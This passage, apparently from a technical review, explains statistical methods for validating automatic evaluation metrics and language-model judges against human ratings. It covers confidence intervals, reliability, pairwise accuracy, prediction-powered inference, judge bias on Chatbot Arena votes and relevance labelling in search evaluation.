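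Some individual results also differ from the averages. For four of the six qualities in a set of stories, including complexity and surprise, system-level Pearson had the lowest average p-value of the 12 measures. In one set of conversations, pooled Pearson had an average p-value of 0.54 for whether a chatbot uses the facts it was given, compared with 0.21 for system-level Pearson.

### Finer scores and higher correlations

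In their third test, Gao and colleagues varied score granularity, the number of different values a score can take. They expected a judge's correlation with human ratings to rise as its scores became finer, at least until its scores were as fine as the human ones. To make the scores finer, they averaged up to ten ratings of each output by the same judge model. The correlations rose with six of the 12 measures but hardly changed with the other six, which use Kendall's $\tau$ or system-level grouping.

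For GPT-4 Turbo on the 1-to-5 scale, averaging ten ratings instead of using one raised the mean within-system correlation across the datasets from 0.31 to 0.36 and the mean pooled correlation from 0.51 to 0.55. The mean system-level correlation stayed at 0.92.

Averaging ratings also removes noise, so these gains don't come from finer scores alone. A simulation by Gao and colleagues avoids this problem and shows broadly the same pattern. They generated continuous scores for 16 systems and 100 inputs, then divided them into more or fewer levels.

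Finer ratings add little at the system level because a system's average over 100 inputs can take hundreds of values even if each rating is a whole number from 1 to 5. This explains the lack of change there, which they count as a failure to meet their expectation. A measure that isn't affected by the scale is an advantage for someone comparing judges that use different scales.

### A stable measure can reward the wrong thing

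Gao and colleagues' two main tests check whether a measure would give the same result again, not whether the result is right. A rule that ranked metrics alphabetically would give the same ranking on every half of the data and never leave two metrics tied, even though alphabetical order is unrelated to quality.

Pooled Pearson has a milder form of this problem, because it rewards metrics for predicting which inputs are difficult, as the sentinel metrics showed. Gao and colleagues mention this criticism of pooling in their review of earlier work, but their tests can't detect the problem. Differences in input difficulty may even help pooled Pearson do well on these tests, since they cause large and repeatable variation in the scores.

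Within-input Pearson is only slightly less stable than pooled Pearson. Its ranking consistency is 0.768, compared with 0.774 for pooled Pearson, and its average p-value is 0.128, compared with 0.107. This small gain in stability is a poor reason to use the pooled correlation when a developer wants to choose among outputs for the same input.

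## How few systems and noisy human ratings limit the estimate

A system-level correlation has only as many data points as there are systems, however many outputs the raters score. Each system's average human score also contains noise from the raters and from the choice of inputs. The correlation can therefore be far from the value a larger study would give.

### A confidence interval for ten systems

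A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The usual interval for Pearson's $r$ comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts $r$ to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the two ends back:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}, \qquad r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

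For $r$ = 0.9 and ten systems, the Fisher-transformed correlation $z$ is 1.472, and the margin for a 95% confidence interval is $1.96/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.741. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.731 to 2.213, which converts back to correlations of 0.62 to 0.98.

| Systems ($N$) | 95% interval for $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

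Weaker correlations have wider intervals. With ten systems and $r$ = 0.5, the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86. The formula for the interval doesn't include the number of inputs.

Fisher's interval assumes that the systems are independent random draws from the population of interest, and that the two sets of averages are jointly normal. Both assumptions are doubtful for most evaluation datasets. Research groups often submit several versions of one system, and different groups may build on the same base model, so ten submitted systems can provide less information than ten independent ones. Outliers violate the assumption of normality. In the earlier example of five close systems and one very poor one, the unrounded $r$ of 0.985 gives an interval of 0.86 to 1.00, even though the metric had no useful relationship with the human scores of the five close systems.

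Two metrics can differ in quality even when the intervals around their correlations overlap. If both metrics scored the same ten systems, an unusual set of systems would tend to push both correlations in the same direction, so the difference between them may be more certain than either value. A test of the difference has to allow for this. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the WMT organisers adopted the Williams test in 2016 for this purpose, which also uses the correlation between the two metrics. In 2021 they replaced it with a permutation test.

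### What to resample

The bootstrap estimates the same kind of uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. A researcher draws a new dataset at random from the existing one, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. She recalculates the correlation, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

The table of scores has rows for systems and columns for inputs, so she must decide which of them to draw again.

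| Resampled | Kept fixed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Systems | How much could the correlation for these systems change with other inputs? |
| Systems | Inputs | How much could it change with other systems, on these inputs? |
| Both | Neither | How much could it change in a new study with other systems and inputs? |

Resampling only the inputs is enough to show how well a metric ranks the systems in one particular competition. Most users want to apply the metric to future systems and to texts of their own, so they need the interval from resampling both systems and inputs. That interval is usually the widest, and it is rough when there are few systems, because a resample of ten systems contains on average only six or seven different ones.

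Deutsch and colleagues give a 95% bootstrap interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's system-level $\tau$ on SummEval. If there were no ties, the lower end would mean ROUGE-2 orders 46% of system pairs the same way the raters do, slightly worse than chance, and the upper end would mean 92%. The interval is therefore too wide to show whether ROUGE-2 is useless or very good at ranking these systems.

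### Scoring the full test set

Part of this uncertainty is easy to remove. Researchers normally calculate both averages from the inputs that people rated, which is 100 news articles in SummEval. But metric scores cost little, and the full test set contains 11,490 articles. Deutsch and colleagues therefore propose averaging the metric scores over all the test inputs and the human scores over the rated ones:

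$$C_{\text{system}} = c\left(\left(\frac{1}{M_{\text{test}}}\sum_{j=1}^{M_{\text{test}}} x_{ij}\right)_{i=1}^{N},\ \left(\frac{1}{M_{\text{rated}}}\sum_{j=1}^{M_{\text{rated}}} z_{ij}\right)_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

This is also closer to how people use metrics, since the ROUGE score in a paper is normally calculated on the whole test set.

Using over 100 times as many inputs reduced the sampling variance of the metric averages by about 99%, as expected. To test whether this made the rankings more stable, the researchers drew two random sets of inputs, used the metrics to rank the systems on each, and calculated $\tau$ between the two rankings. With 100 inputs, $\tau$ was typically 0.6 to 0.8. With the full test set, the rankings agreed almost perfectly.

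The next table shows how much narrower the confidence intervals became on average.

| Resampled | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 51% | 16% |
| Systems | 1% | 6% |
| Both | 14% | 12% |

The intervals shrank by half on SummEval only when the systems stayed fixed. Scoring the full test set is worth doing because it takes little effort, but most of the uncertainty remains for someone who wants to generalise to new systems.

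Noise in the human scores also limits the estimate. Two human rankings from different random sets of 100 inputs agreed at only about 0.8 to 0.85, and on SummEval this agreement was already levelling off as the number of inputs grew. Deutsch and colleagues expect that collecting enough extra ratings could be too expensive, and suggest instead making ratings more consistent by improving raters' training or instructions.

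### Reliability and attenuation

Educational testers have long had a measure for this kind of noise. They treat an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores, which Xiao and colleagues apply to metrics and human ratings alike:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

When human ratings are averaged for each system, $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_E^2$ is the residual variance divided by the number of rated inputs. In the running variance example, the variance between systems is 0.10 and the residual variance is 0.60, so with 100 rated inputs the reliability is $0.10/(0.10+0.006)$, or 0.94.

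Noise in either set of scores lowers their correlation, an effect called attenuation. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_z}$$

where $R_x$ is the reliability of the metric averages and $R_z$ that of the human averages. The true correlation can't be more than 1, so the observed one should not exceed $\sqrt{R_x R_z}$, apart from chance.

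A perfect metric would give the exact true quality of every system, so $R_x$ would be 1. The table shows how highly such a metric could correlate with human ratings averaged over 100 inputs.

| Variance between systems | Noise in the averages | Reliability | Perfect metric's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

In the second row, the systems are closer in quality but the raters are just as careful. A correlation of 0.75 would look mediocre there, although it is close to the maximum. Raising the reliability to 0.9 would take 54 rated inputs in the first row and 540 in the second.

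Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_z}$ estimates what it would be without noise. With few systems, this correction can produce impossible values above 1, and like the correction for a narrow range, it magnifies chance errors. It also assumes independent errors, which isn't quite true when the metric and the raters score the same outputs. If a system does unusually well on the chosen inputs, its average metric score and average human rating will both be too high. In the running example, attenuation alone would lower the true correlation of 0.9 to 0.85, but these shared errors raise it to 0.87.

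### Estimating reliability from the ratings

Nobody observes true scores directly, so researchers estimate reliability from how consistently the inputs separate the systems. One common estimate is Cronbach's $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{M}{M-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\big)}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Var}(z_j)$ is the variance across systems of the scores on input $j$, and the denominator is the variance of the systems' total scores. If the inputs rank the systems similarly, the totals spread out and $\alpha$ approaches 1. In the invented table of three systems and three inputs, the human scores have variances of 2.33, 1.00 and 2.33 on the three inputs, and the systems' totals of 6, 9 and 12 have a variance of 9. This gives $\alpha$ = 0.56, so three inputs are far too few.

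Xiao and colleagues calculated $\alpha$ for the SummEval ratings, in which three experts scored each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each expert and quality, $\alpha$ was between 0.91 and 0.98, above the conventional threshold of 0.9. This seems to suggest that noise in the human scores is a minor problem.

The experts agreed with each other much less. For fluency, each expert's ratings had an $\alpha$ of at least 0.95, but the system rankings of two of them agreed at a $\tau$ of only 0.40. This is because $\alpha$ counts anything an expert does consistently as part of the true score. An expert who always dislikes long sentences will mark down the same systems on article after article, which raises $\alpha$ even if no other expert shares the dislike. A study that relies on one rater therefore needs evidence that raters agree, as well as a high $\alpha$.

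Reliability can also be used to calculate the standard error of measurement, which is the typical error in a system's average. It equals $\sigma_X\sqrt{1-R}$, where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the observed averages. For the metric METEOR on SummEval, Xiao and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.38 (after rescaling the scores) and an $\alpha$ of 0.966, so the standard error is 0.07. They conclude that a difference of less than 0.07 between two systems is of limited interest. This threshold is lenient because both averages contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $0.07\sqrt{2}$, or 0.10, so two systems would have to differ by about 0.19 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

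### When a metric beats a small human study

Since average human ratings are noisy, a disagreement between a metric and the raters doesn't always mean the metric is wrong. In the 2020 WMT metrics task, the first human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about which of two translation systems was better. The organisers had people evaluate the translations again, and the second result favoured the metrics.

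Wei and Jia explain such cases by treating human studies and metrics as two ways to estimate the same quantity, the difference between the average ratings two systems would get from unlimited human judgements. Human studies are unbiased, since their errors average out to zero over many repeats, but their results vary a lot. A metric's results vary little because it can score thousands of outputs, but they are biased.

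Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B on a 100-point scale, and single human ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 independent ratings per system, the estimated difference has a standard error of $25\sqrt{2/100}$, or 3.5 points, so B will have the higher average 39% of the time. A metric converted to the same scale might estimate the difference with a standard error of only 0.3 points. If the metric's bias reduces the expected difference from 1 point to 0.5, B will score higher only 5% of the time. But if the bias changes the expected difference to −0.5, B will score higher 95% of the time.

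Wei and Jia's division of pairwise error into noise, bias and variance follows from this view. For one pair of systems,

$$\text{observed error} = c_0 \times \text{noise} + \text{bias} + c_1 \times \text{variance}$$

- Noise is the probability that the human study picks the wrong system.
- Bias is 1 if the metric would pick the wrong system with unlimited test data, and 0 otherwise.
- Variance is the probability that the metric's choice on a limited test set differs from its choice with unlimited data.
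- $c_1$ is 1 if the bias is 0, and −1 if the bias is 1, because a chance deviation from a wrong choice is a correction.
- $c_0$ is twice the probability that the metric picks the truly better system, minus 1. Noisy human labels make a good metric look worse and a bad one look better.

For example, if the human study is wrong 10% of the time and an unbiased metric is wrong 5% of the time, then $c_0$ is 0.9 and the observed error is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0 + 0.05$, or 14%, nearly three times the metric's true error rate.

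On the WMT data, a repeat of the human evaluation would have disagreed with the original on 6.5% of the 1,324 system pairs. BERTScore's error of 10.2% is easier to judge against that figure than against zero. Even a method that always picked the truly better system would have disagreed with the human labels on 4.7% of pairs. Wei and Jia recommend publishing this limit next to the metrics' results so that readers can see how much the metrics could still improve.

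They identify two settings in which a metric can do better than people. The first is when the human study is small. Averaged over all the pairs, BERTScore was as accurate as a study with about 600 ratings per system, so a smaller study would have made more mistakes. They also calculated the result for a "perfect annotator", who gives each translation the average score that an unlimited number of raters would give it. BERTScore was as accurate as about 300 of this annotator's ratings, half as many, which implies that about half of the variance in ordinary ratings comes from the raters and the rest from real differences between translations. Asking more people to rate the same translations could reduce only the variance from raters.

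In the second setting, the two systems are close in quality. At a 5% significance level, a study needs about $26\sigma^2/\delta^2$ ratings per system to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If $\sigma$ is 20 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 10,400 ratings per system. Wei and Jia find that detecting a 1-point difference in WMT takes at least 10,000 ratings, even from a perfect annotator. The top five Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 differed by less than 3 points.

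BERTScore values differed significantly in over half of the pairs whose human ratings did not. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with 600 ratings, because the system with the significantly higher score can still be the worse one. When two systems are almost equal, a small bias in the metric is enough to reverse their order.

The figure of 600 also depends on the raters, most of whom were crowd workers. Professional linguists notice different faults and can rank systems differently. BERTScore may be equivalent to more or fewer than 600 crowd ratings if both are judged against the linguists' ratings.

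### Soft pairwise accuracy

Ordinary pairwise accuracy penalises every misordered pair equally, however uncertain the human ranking is. Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues proposed, instead gives partial credit according to how certain both rankings are. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take two systems, $i$ and $j$, and calculate the difference between their average human scores.
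2. For each input, swap the two systems' scores or leave them as they are, at random, and recalculate the difference. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Let $p^h_{ij}$ be the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the original one. A value near 0 means that $i$ is clearly better, a value near 1 means that $j$ is clearly better, and 0.5 means that the scores don't separate them.
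4. Do the same with the metric scores to get $p^m_{ij}$.
5. Give the metric a credit of $1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|$ for the pair, and average the credits over all pairs.

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|\right)$$

The table compares the credit for five invented pairs under the two measures.

| Raters | Metric | $p^h$ | $p^m$ | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
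|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ clearly better | $i$ clearly better | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| $i$ clearly better | Almost tied | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Almost tied | $i$ clearly better | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Almost tied | Almost tied | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| $i$ clearly better | $j$ clearly better | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the fourth row, neither the raters nor the metric can separate the two systems, but pairwise accuracy counts the pair as completely wrong because the average differences have opposite signs.

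Thompson and colleagues compared the two measures on six language pairs from WMT 2022 and 2023. They removed systems at random, ranked the metrics again, and checked how closely the new ranking matched the one from all systems. The rankings changed less under soft pairwise accuracy in every language pair. Thompson and colleagues also varied the number of rated translations per system for two strong metrics, MetricX-23 and XCOMET. Soft pairwise accuracy had narrower confidence intervals, which reached their final width with fewer translations.

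Soft pairwise accuracy also separates metrics that pairwise accuracy ties. On the 2022 English-to-German data, the 21 metrics had only 11 distinct pairwise accuracy values. With soft pairwise accuracy, each metric had its own value, and 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy. Across the six language pairs, soft pairwise accuracy produced 31% more significant differences on average, and significance tests divided the metrics into 40% more groups.

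A $p$-value depends on the number of inputs and the amount of noise as well as the difference in quality, which makes soft pairwise accuracy harder to interpret. If the raters correctly prefer $i$ but have scored too few outputs to be sure, $p^h$ might be 0.30. A precise metric that detects the same difference with a $p^m$ of 0.01 gets a credit of only 0.71, while a noisier metric with a $p^m$ of 0.30 gets full credit. The precise metric loses credit because it is less noisy, which is the advantage that Wei and Jia describe. With many more ratings, $p^h$ would move towards 0 for any real difference in favour of $i$, and soft pairwise accuracy would almost equal pairwise accuracy.

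*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* calls soft pairwise accuracy a heuristic because $p$-values don't measure effect size and aren't calibrated probabilities. On the paper's six WMT datasets, it separated more pairs of metrics than Spearman's $\rho$ or Kendall's $\tau$ did at the system level, but fewer than Pearson's $r$.

### How much human rating a metric saves

Instead of choosing between a noisy human study and a biased metric, a researcher can combine them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applies a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to the comparison of two systems. People rate both systems' outputs on $L$ inputs, and the metric scores both systems on those inputs and on $U$ further ones. The estimated difference in quality is

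$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_L + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_U - \bar{f}_L)$$

where $\bar{d}_L$ is the average difference in human scores on the rated inputs, and $\bar{f}_L$ and $\bar{f}_U$ are the average differences in metric scores on the rated and unrated inputs. The number $\lambda$ converts metric points into human points, and the researcher estimates it from the rated inputs.

Suppose raters score system A an average of 2 points higher than system B on 100 inputs. The metric scores A 6 points higher on the same inputs, but only 4 points higher on 1,000 others. The rated inputs seem to have favoured A by chance. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the corrected estimate is $2 + 0.2 \times (4 - 6)$, or 1.6 points. If the metric unfairly gave A an extra 10 points on every input, the estimate would be the same, because the extra points would be in both metric averages and cancel.

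The metric no longer has to be unbiased. It only has to help predict on which inputs A does better than usual against B. When there are many more unrated inputs than rated ones and $\lambda$ has its best value, the variance of the estimate falls by a share equal to

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big[z_{1j} - z_{2j},\ x_{1j} - x_{2j}\big]^2$$

The share of human ratings that a metric saves in comparing two systems is the squared Pearson correlation, across inputs, between the systems' differences in human scores and their differences in metric scores. With a correlation of 0.5, 75 rated inputs give as precise a result as 100 would without the metric. Saving half of the ratings takes a correlation of 0.71. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) is the average of this share over all pairs of systems.

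Although PPSR measures how useful a metric is for comparing systems, it depends on how well the metric scores individual outputs. The input effects cancel, and the difference between the two system effects is the same for every input, so only the residuals affect the correlation. In the running variance example, the residuals correlate at 0.3, so the metric saves 9% of the ratings, despite its system-level correlation of 0.87. With biased system effects, the system-level correlation fell to −0.17, but the metric would still save 9%. PPSR therefore ranks real metrics more like pairwise difference Pearson, which compares outputs for the same input, than like system-level measures.

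In practice, metrics often save few human ratings. The absolute correlation between score differences, averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems, was 0.17 to 0.25 on the six datasets. Correlations of that size would save only about 3% to 6% of the ratings, though the best metrics do better.

Even so, combining the metric with human ratings is much safer than relying on the metric alone. In one test, 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a prompted language model, were very narrow but contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA's scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the ratings alone.

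With very small samples, the standard version of the test can produce too many false positives. In simulations with 20 rated inputs and no true difference between the systems, it gave a significant result 7% to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The rate for a permutation test stayed close to 5%.

A simpler way to reduce the number of ratings needed is to have people rate both systems on the same inputs, so that the difficulty of the inputs cancels out. On the six datasets, using different inputs for each system would have increased the variance of the human estimate by between 16% and 181% on average, a much larger effect than the saving from a typical metric.

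## Language-model judges that pass one check and fail another

Researchers can compare a language-model judge with people on single verdicts or on the ranking of systems that those verdicts produce. They often expect the judge to do better on rankings, because many of its errors on single outputs cancel in the averages. JuStRank, a benchmark by Gera and colleagues (2025), compares the rankings from 48 versions of judges with a human-based leaderboard. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes JuStRank as showing that a judge's quality on single verdicts and on rankings can diverge. Recent studies have found some judges that do better on rankings and others that do better on single verdicts, for several reasons.

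### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim tested this expectation in a preregistered study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the verdicts. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous systems and vote for the better response. The comparisons covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs, and left out votes for a tie. Five language models from three companies judged each comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped. If the two verdicts didn't favour the same system, the result counted as a tie.

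For single verdicts, the researchers used Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects the share of matching verdicts for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, given how often the judge and the voters chose each option. A Bradley–Terry model, fitted once to the votes and once to each judge's choices, ranks the systems. It gives each system a strength $s_i$ such that system $i$ beats system $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$.

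| Judge | $\kappa$ | $\tau_b$ | System pairs ordered differently | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 of 36 | 14.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 of 36 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 of 36 | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 of 36 | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 of 36 | 22.1% |

Han and Kim predicted a median $\kappa$ below 0.6 and a median $\tau_b$ above 0.8. The median $\kappa$ was 0.217, but the median $\tau_b$ was only 0.667. Excluding GPT-6 Luna raises the median $\tau_b$ to 0.778, which is still below the predicted 0.8.

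The values of $\kappa$ are low partly because no vote in the data is a tie, so every tie from a judge counts as a mismatch. If the votes are split evenly between the left and right responses, a judge with Sonnet's share of ties can't have a $\kappa$ above 0.77. Sonnet's actual $\kappa$ means it agreed with the voter in about 64% of the comparisons where it named a winner.

Each comparison also has only one vote, and another user might have voted differently. In 23 pairs of systems, voters preferred one system at least 60% of the time. For 22 of these pairs, samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite almost always favoured the same system as the full set of votes. Samples of 25 human votes did so reliably for only 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite therefore have a low $\kappa$ partly because single votes are noisy.

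### What random errors would do to a ranking

Han and Kim used a random-error model to check whether a judge's ranking could be explained by mistakes that favour no system in particular. The model keeps the judge's share of ties, $t$, and the share of its other verdicts that match the vote, $a$, but places the disagreements at random. If $w_H$ is the share of votes that one system wins against another, the expected share from such a judge is

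$$w_J = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-t)(2a-1)\left(w_H - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors therefore multiply every win rate's distance from 50% by the same factor. They don't change which system is expected to win, but they make sampling noise more likely to hide the difference. For Sonnet the factor is about 0.25, so a win rate of 60% among voters becomes 52.5%. With about 120 comparisons per pair, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the wrong system would come out ahead about 27% of the time. For Luna the factor is only about 0.06, so 60% becomes 50.6%. The full ranking is more reliable than any one pair, because each system is compared with seven others on average.

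For every judge, the observed $\tau_b$ was within the range that contained 95% of the values from the random-error model, so random mistakes could have produced all five rankings, including Luna's. Han and Kim point out that this doesn't show the mistakes were random. Each judge gives only one ranking of nine systems, and $\tau_b$ reflects how many pairs are in the wrong order but not which ones. For two unrelated rankings of nine systems, $\tau$ has a standard deviation of 0.27, so values far from zero are common.

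### Which systems the judges favoured

The scores for each company's systems help show whether the judges' errors are random or systematic. The table shows how much higher or lower each judge scored those systems than voters did, with a win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Each value comes from 870 to 2,163 comparisons, so chance is unlikely to produce a difference of 0.1.

| | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
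|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks among voters | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Opus | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.190 | −0.159 | +0.101 |
| Sonnet | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.169 | −0.154 | +0.072 |
| Haiku | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.032 | −0.066 | −0.104 |
| Luna | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.145 | −0.125 | +0.245 |
| Flash-Lite | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.062 | −0.105 | −0.110 |

Random errors pull win rates towards 50%, so they should lower the scores of the top systems, raise those of the bottom ones and hardly change those in the middle. This may partly explain Luna's high scores for Anthropic's systems, but not its low scores for the middle-ranked Alibaba and Mistral systems. Random errors also can't explain why Opus and Sonnet raised the scores of systems at both ends and lowered those in the middle. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

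Han and Kim count Flash-Lite, a Google model, among the judges that favour their own company's systems. But Haiku, an Anthropic model, has almost the same pattern. Both scored the systems that voters liked best even higher than the voters did, and the systems they liked least even lower. A judge that is less noisy than individual voters would do the same, so we can't tell from the data how much of Flash-Lite's preference for Google is bias.

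It is also unclear why Luna did so badly. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, whereas Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning. The results also don't show that Opus and Sonnet are worse judges of quality than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite. The votes measure what users preferred, and a judge could differ from them because it gives more weight to correctness than to presentation.

A judge's consistency does not show how well it agrees with voters. Opus was the most consistent judge when the order of the responses changed (89.4% of comparisons, against 83.0% for Haiku), but Haiku's ranking was much closer to the voters'.

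### When two judges agree

Researchers without human ratings often repeat an evaluation with a second judge. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of systems with a statistically significant winner among voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite each found the right winner in 22 pairs and made the same mistake in the remaining pair, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. Luna found a significant winner in only 14 pairs and was right in seven. When Luna and either of the other two agreed, they were right in seven of eight pairs, but that left 15 pairs without a conclusion.

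Adding a second judge can expose a bad one, but many conclusions are lost in the process. Without human votes, a researcher can't tell which of the two is bad. Even when the judges agree, they may be making the same mistake.

In single comparisons where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, but noisy votes could also explain this. If 15% of users voted for a response that most people would consider worse, three perfect judges would all disagree with those votes. Han and Kim found signs of such noise. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about a pair of systems, and they disagreed with the voter together less often when one system was clearly more popular. Separating the two explanations would require several votes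 on each comparison.

### Document labels and rankings of search systems

In search evaluation, assessors usually label individual documents as relevant or irrelevant to a topic, sometimes with several grades of relevance, rather than rating a system's output as a whole. A formula then computes a system's score from the labels of the documents it retrieves. A common formula, nDCG@10, uses the ten highest-ranked documents and gives more weight to those near the top. Much of the data comes from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST.

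Assessors can't label every document, and new systems often retrieve some that nobody has judged. The standard solution is to treat unjudged documents as irrelevant. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, compared this rule with language-model judges and with classifiers trained separately for each topic. They kept 256 human labels per topic from a 2020 TREC dataset, used each method to fill in the rest, and then ranked the systems that had originally taken part.

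The table shows some of the results. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ measures agreement on labels, and Spearman's $\rho$ compares the rankings of systems. Precision at 50 is the share of a system's top 50 documents that are relevant.

| Source of the missing labels | $\alpha$ | $\rho$, nDCG@10 | $\rho$, precision at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All irrelevant | −0.34 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, Arabzadeh and Clarke's prompt | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
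| Ministral-3, UMBRELA prompt | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Classifiers trained on 256 labels | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

An $\alpha$ of −0.34 seems to mean that the rule gets relevance backwards, but this is a result of how $\alpha$ treats constant labels. The coefficient is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels from both sources were mixed together and paired at random. Suppose a share $p$ of the documents is relevant and a method calls all of them irrelevant. Then $D_o$ is $p$. Only $p/2$ of the mixed labels are "relevant", so $D_e$ is $2 \times \frac{p}{2}\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)$, and $\alpha$ works out as $-p/(2-p)$. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, who reused these data, report that about half of the evaluation documents are relevant, which gives an $\alpha$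 of −0.33. Cohen's $\kappa$ would be exactly zero for the same labels.

The $\rho$ of 0.70 comes entirely from the 256 human labels per topic that Gienapp and colleagues kept, because if every document were labelled irrelevant, all systems would score zero and there would be no ranking. The result mainly shows how much of the ranking a partial set of human labels can recover, although Gienapp and colleagues see it as evidence that rankings are robust to very different labels. The same human labels also raise the language-model judges' $\rho$, so the judges' own labels account for only part of it.

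Gienapp and colleagues call $\rho$ a system-level correlation, but they calculated it for each topic and averaged the results, which makes it a within-input correlation. The true system-level correlation could be much higher.

In the table, GPT-4o agrees more with the human labels, but Ministral-3 has the higher $\rho$. Their confidence intervals for nDCG@10 overlap, however. Gienapp and colleagues suggest that language models judge relevance more leniently than the assessors, but do so consistently for all systems. Lenient labels lower $\alpha$ wherever they differ from the assessors' labels, but they do not change the ranking of systems if every system's score rises by about the same amount.

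### Similar label agreement, different rankings

Leniency is harmless only if it doesn't favour some systems over others. Agichtein and colleagues provide a clear test of this. Their method, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python programs for each search topic. Each program grades every passage using word patterns and simple statistics, and the passage's final grade is the average of the three grades, rounded down. The researchers used these final grades to rank the systems, or "runs", submitted to TREC, and compared the grades with those of NIST's assessors.

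They also tested three simple baselines. Embedding cutoffs grade a passage by how similar its numerical representation, produced by a neural network, is to the query's. BM25 cutoffs grade it with a long-established formula based on matching words. The lexical classifier is a statistical model that uses word-matching features and is trained on a language model's labels.

| Source of labels | $\alpha$, 2019 | $\tau$, 2019 | $\alpha$, 2020 | $\tau$, 2020 |
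|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecJudges | 0.613 | 0.905 | 0.483 | 0.903 |
| Embedding cutoffs | 0.378 | 0.867 | 0.250 | 0.856 |
| Lexical classifier | 0.307 | 0.027 | 0.281 | 0.302 |
| BM25 cutoffs | 0.151 | −0.559 | 0.056 | −0.174 |

In 2020 the lexical classifier agreed slightly better with the assessors' labels than the embedding cutoffs, but it ranked the runs far worse. The BM25 cutoffs had a small positive $\alpha$ but ranked the runs partly backwards. Agichtein and colleagues explain that these cutoffs give the highest grades to the passages that BM25-like runs retrieve. The errors therefore always help the same runs, and adding more topics wouldn't remove them.

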